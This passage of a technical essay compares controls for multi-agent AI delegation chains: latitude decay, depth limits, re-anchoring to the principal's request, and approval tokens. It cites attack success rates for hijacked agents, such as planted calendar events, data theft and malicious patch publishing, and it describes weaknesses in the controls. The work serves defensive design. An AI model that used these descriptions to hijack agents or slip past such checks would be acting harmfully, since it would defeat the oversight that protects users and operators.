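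A longer chain can also block more legitimate actions here, because the system refuses an action when a record it needs is missing or out of date. If publishing depends on the condition of all five agents above the release agent, and each record is available 99 per cent of the time, the system will block 4.9 per cent of legitimate releases. The operator can reduce that share by making the decision depend on fewer agents, at the risk of leaving out one whose condition matters.

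### Sending the original request along

Unlike these controls, re-anchoring can restore a restriction that has dropped out of a message. The system copies the principal's request word for word from its own records and passes it on with the caller's restated task.

An agent that reads the principal's request can use its judgement when the wording is vague, but an agent that an attacker controls can ignore the request. Software can instead turn the request into rules and check each action against them. This works even if the agent is compromised, but it handles vague requests badly. The re-anchoring defence in MasDrift took the software approach and reduced unauthorised actions with little loss in task completion.

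*Bounded Agents* includes a similar check. Whoever starts the session declares its purpose by listing the permitted resources and types of action, along with prohibitions that override every permission. The agents can't edit the list. When the researcher inserted an attacker's actions into a single agent's work, this check was the main reason that the success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and that of manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Those tests measured protection against a hijacked agent. They did not measure whether the check recovers a restriction lost when instructions are restated.

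Eighteen attacks still got through, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the legitimate task. Most of these planted a calendar event while the agent was doing a task that also involved writing data. A check based only on the type of action can't distinguish these attacks from the task.

### Asking the principal again

For irreversible actions, the system can require new approval from the principal. *Bounded Agents* scores each action on irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity. Above a threshold, the agent needs a single-use approval token. The token contains a fingerprint of the action, its target and its parameters, so approval to delete a test database can't authorise deleting a customer database. In the paper's own attack tests, the software rejected expired tokens, reused tokens and tokens submitted with altered parameters.

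A token solves the problem of relayed approvals because software can verify it as easily after ten hops as after one. Without a token, the subagent has to judge the caller's report that the principal agreed. The token also answers part of the accountability argument, since it records that someone accepted this particular action.

An agent shouldn't be able to avoid an approval requirement by delegating. Under the rules of Tripathi and colleagues, if any agent on a path needs approval for an action, every agent further along the path needs it too. For example, if a coding agent must ask before deleting files, a subagent that it gives the deletion to must also ask, even if the subagent's own rules are looser.

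Approval requests take up the principal's attention. *Bounded Agents* suggests choosing the threshold so that the "approval burden" stays below 15 per cent. If that means 15 per cent of actions, a three-level MasDrift team making 69 tool calls could send its user ten requests per task, far more than the one or two that re-anchoring produced. Requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions would be easier on the user.

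### The patch under four rules

Suppose the principal asks the bug-fix team to release the patch to beta testers only. Every caller passes on as much latitude as its rule allows, and every agent has the publishing tool. As before, publishing needs a latitude of 0.6.

| Rule | Does the patch ship? | What could a compromised tester do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling alone | Yes | Publish a malicious patch to all users |
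| Decay, d = 0.9 | No, the release agent has 0.59 | Publish a malicious patch to all users, with its latitude of 0.66 |
| Ceiling, depth limit of three | No, the chain stops at the coder | Nothing, because the coder can't call a tester |
| Ceiling, original request checked before publishing | Yes, to beta testers | Send a malicious patch to beta testers only |

Decay does worst here because it stops the honest release agent but lets the compromised tester publish. Lowering d to 0.88 would stop the tester too, but the coder would still have 0.68, which is enough to publish, so an attacker could take over the coder instead.

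The depth limit removes both the tester and the danger it poses. The builder would probably have the coder test and publish its own patch instead. An attacker who controlled the coder could then release a malicious patch that no other agent had checked.

The check against the request protects everyone outside the beta group, but it doesn't examine the patch, so a malicious patch would pass because the principal asked for a patch. The results for *Bounded Agents* show the same weakness on another benchmark, InjecAgent, where its software blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4 per cent of the attacks that did direct harm. Those attacks needed only one action, of a type the agent was allowed to take.

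More checks could close some of this gap. If the coder signs the file it produced, the release software can refuse any other file, so the tester can't swap in its own. The tester could still report that a faulty patch had passed, unless software outside the agent ran the tests. Under the ceiling, the builder can also leave publishing out of the tester's role.

### When decay is the better choice

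All these controls need something that may be missing, such as a gateway that every agent goes through, a stored copy of the request, or a principal who answers. Where these are missing, cutting latitude along the chain can be the best protection available. Four conditions favour it, especially when they occur together.

Unknown agents from several organisations are the clearest case, because one company's monitor and gateway don't cover another's agents. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of delegation: to a subagent whose abilities the caller knows fully, to an agent it has established trust with, and to one it has never worked with. They expect the costs and the caller's confidence to differ between them. As in the refund example, cutting trust once for each company makes sense if the recipient can count the companies involved, and a fixed limit is safer if it can't.

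Decay can also help when nobody can reach the principal. For example, a chain may be running overnight on a request that doesn't make clear whether to delete an old archive, while the person who could decide is asleep. Giving later agents less latitude prevents the deletion but lets them keep reading and drafting. If the deletion can wait until morning, though, queuing the question is better than refusing the action for good.

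The evidence for a multiplier is strongest when the relay models are weak. A d of 0.97 would roughly match the losses of the tiny model in Zeng's experiment when it wrote prose, while 0.9 would exaggerate them. Sending the original request along with the message, where possible, is still better than decay, but a model that garbles a short brief may also misread the original.

Irreversible actions can justify a cut in trust that reversible ones don't, because an agent needs more confidence when the stakes are higher. Where agents can check neither the source nor the result, a designer could apply decay to deletions and payments and only the ceiling to searching and drafting.

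### A single point of failure

The main objection to checking the source is that every agent then depends on one stored request and the software that guards it. An attacker who alters the request changes the standard for the whole chain. *Bounded Agents* assumes that attackers can't break into its policy software, signing keys, approval service or audit store, and Khan and Syed make a similar assumption. An ordinary mistake can also do great damage. When the researcher removed one pair of actions from the list of forbidden pairs in *Bounded Agents*, the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9 per cent.

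Decay also depends on trusted software, which has to count the hops, store each agent's latitude and refuse actions that exceed it. An attacker who controls that software can reset the count to zero. A system with reliable decay already has most of what a source check needs, and adding the check means protecting one more record.

A source check can also be designed to refuse actions but never permit them. An action must then pass the ceiling as well, so a broken check that approves everything leaves the chain no worse off than the ceiling alone would. *Bounded Agents* departs from this by lifting the ban on a pair of actions that the policy forbids in combination if the declared purpose explicitly authorises them, so a forged or careless declaration could weaken another control. The paper's bans on longer sequences of actions have no such exception, and a designer could treat pairs the same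 way.

That doesn't help if the request was wrong when the system stored it. Tripathi and colleagues express the problem as an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

Their proofs concern the last term. If malware on the principal's computer changes the request before the system records it, every later check will rely on wrong facts and approve the wrong thing. For the few actions where this matters most, a system can seek approval from people who don't rely on the stored request. Ibrahim and Li describe delegations that need approval from a set number of people. If three people each wrongly approve one bad action in ten, independently of one another, requiring two approvals lets through 2.8 per cent of bad actions. Their errors won't be independent if all three rely on the same misleading summary from the chain, so each needs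 to see the actual file or payment.

A central check can also fail by going offline. *Bounded Agents* refuses every action when it can't reach its audit store, so one outage would stop every chain that uses it. That is safe, but a designer could instead let agents read, draft and keep a local log under the ceiling during an outage, and hold irreversible actions until the check comes back.
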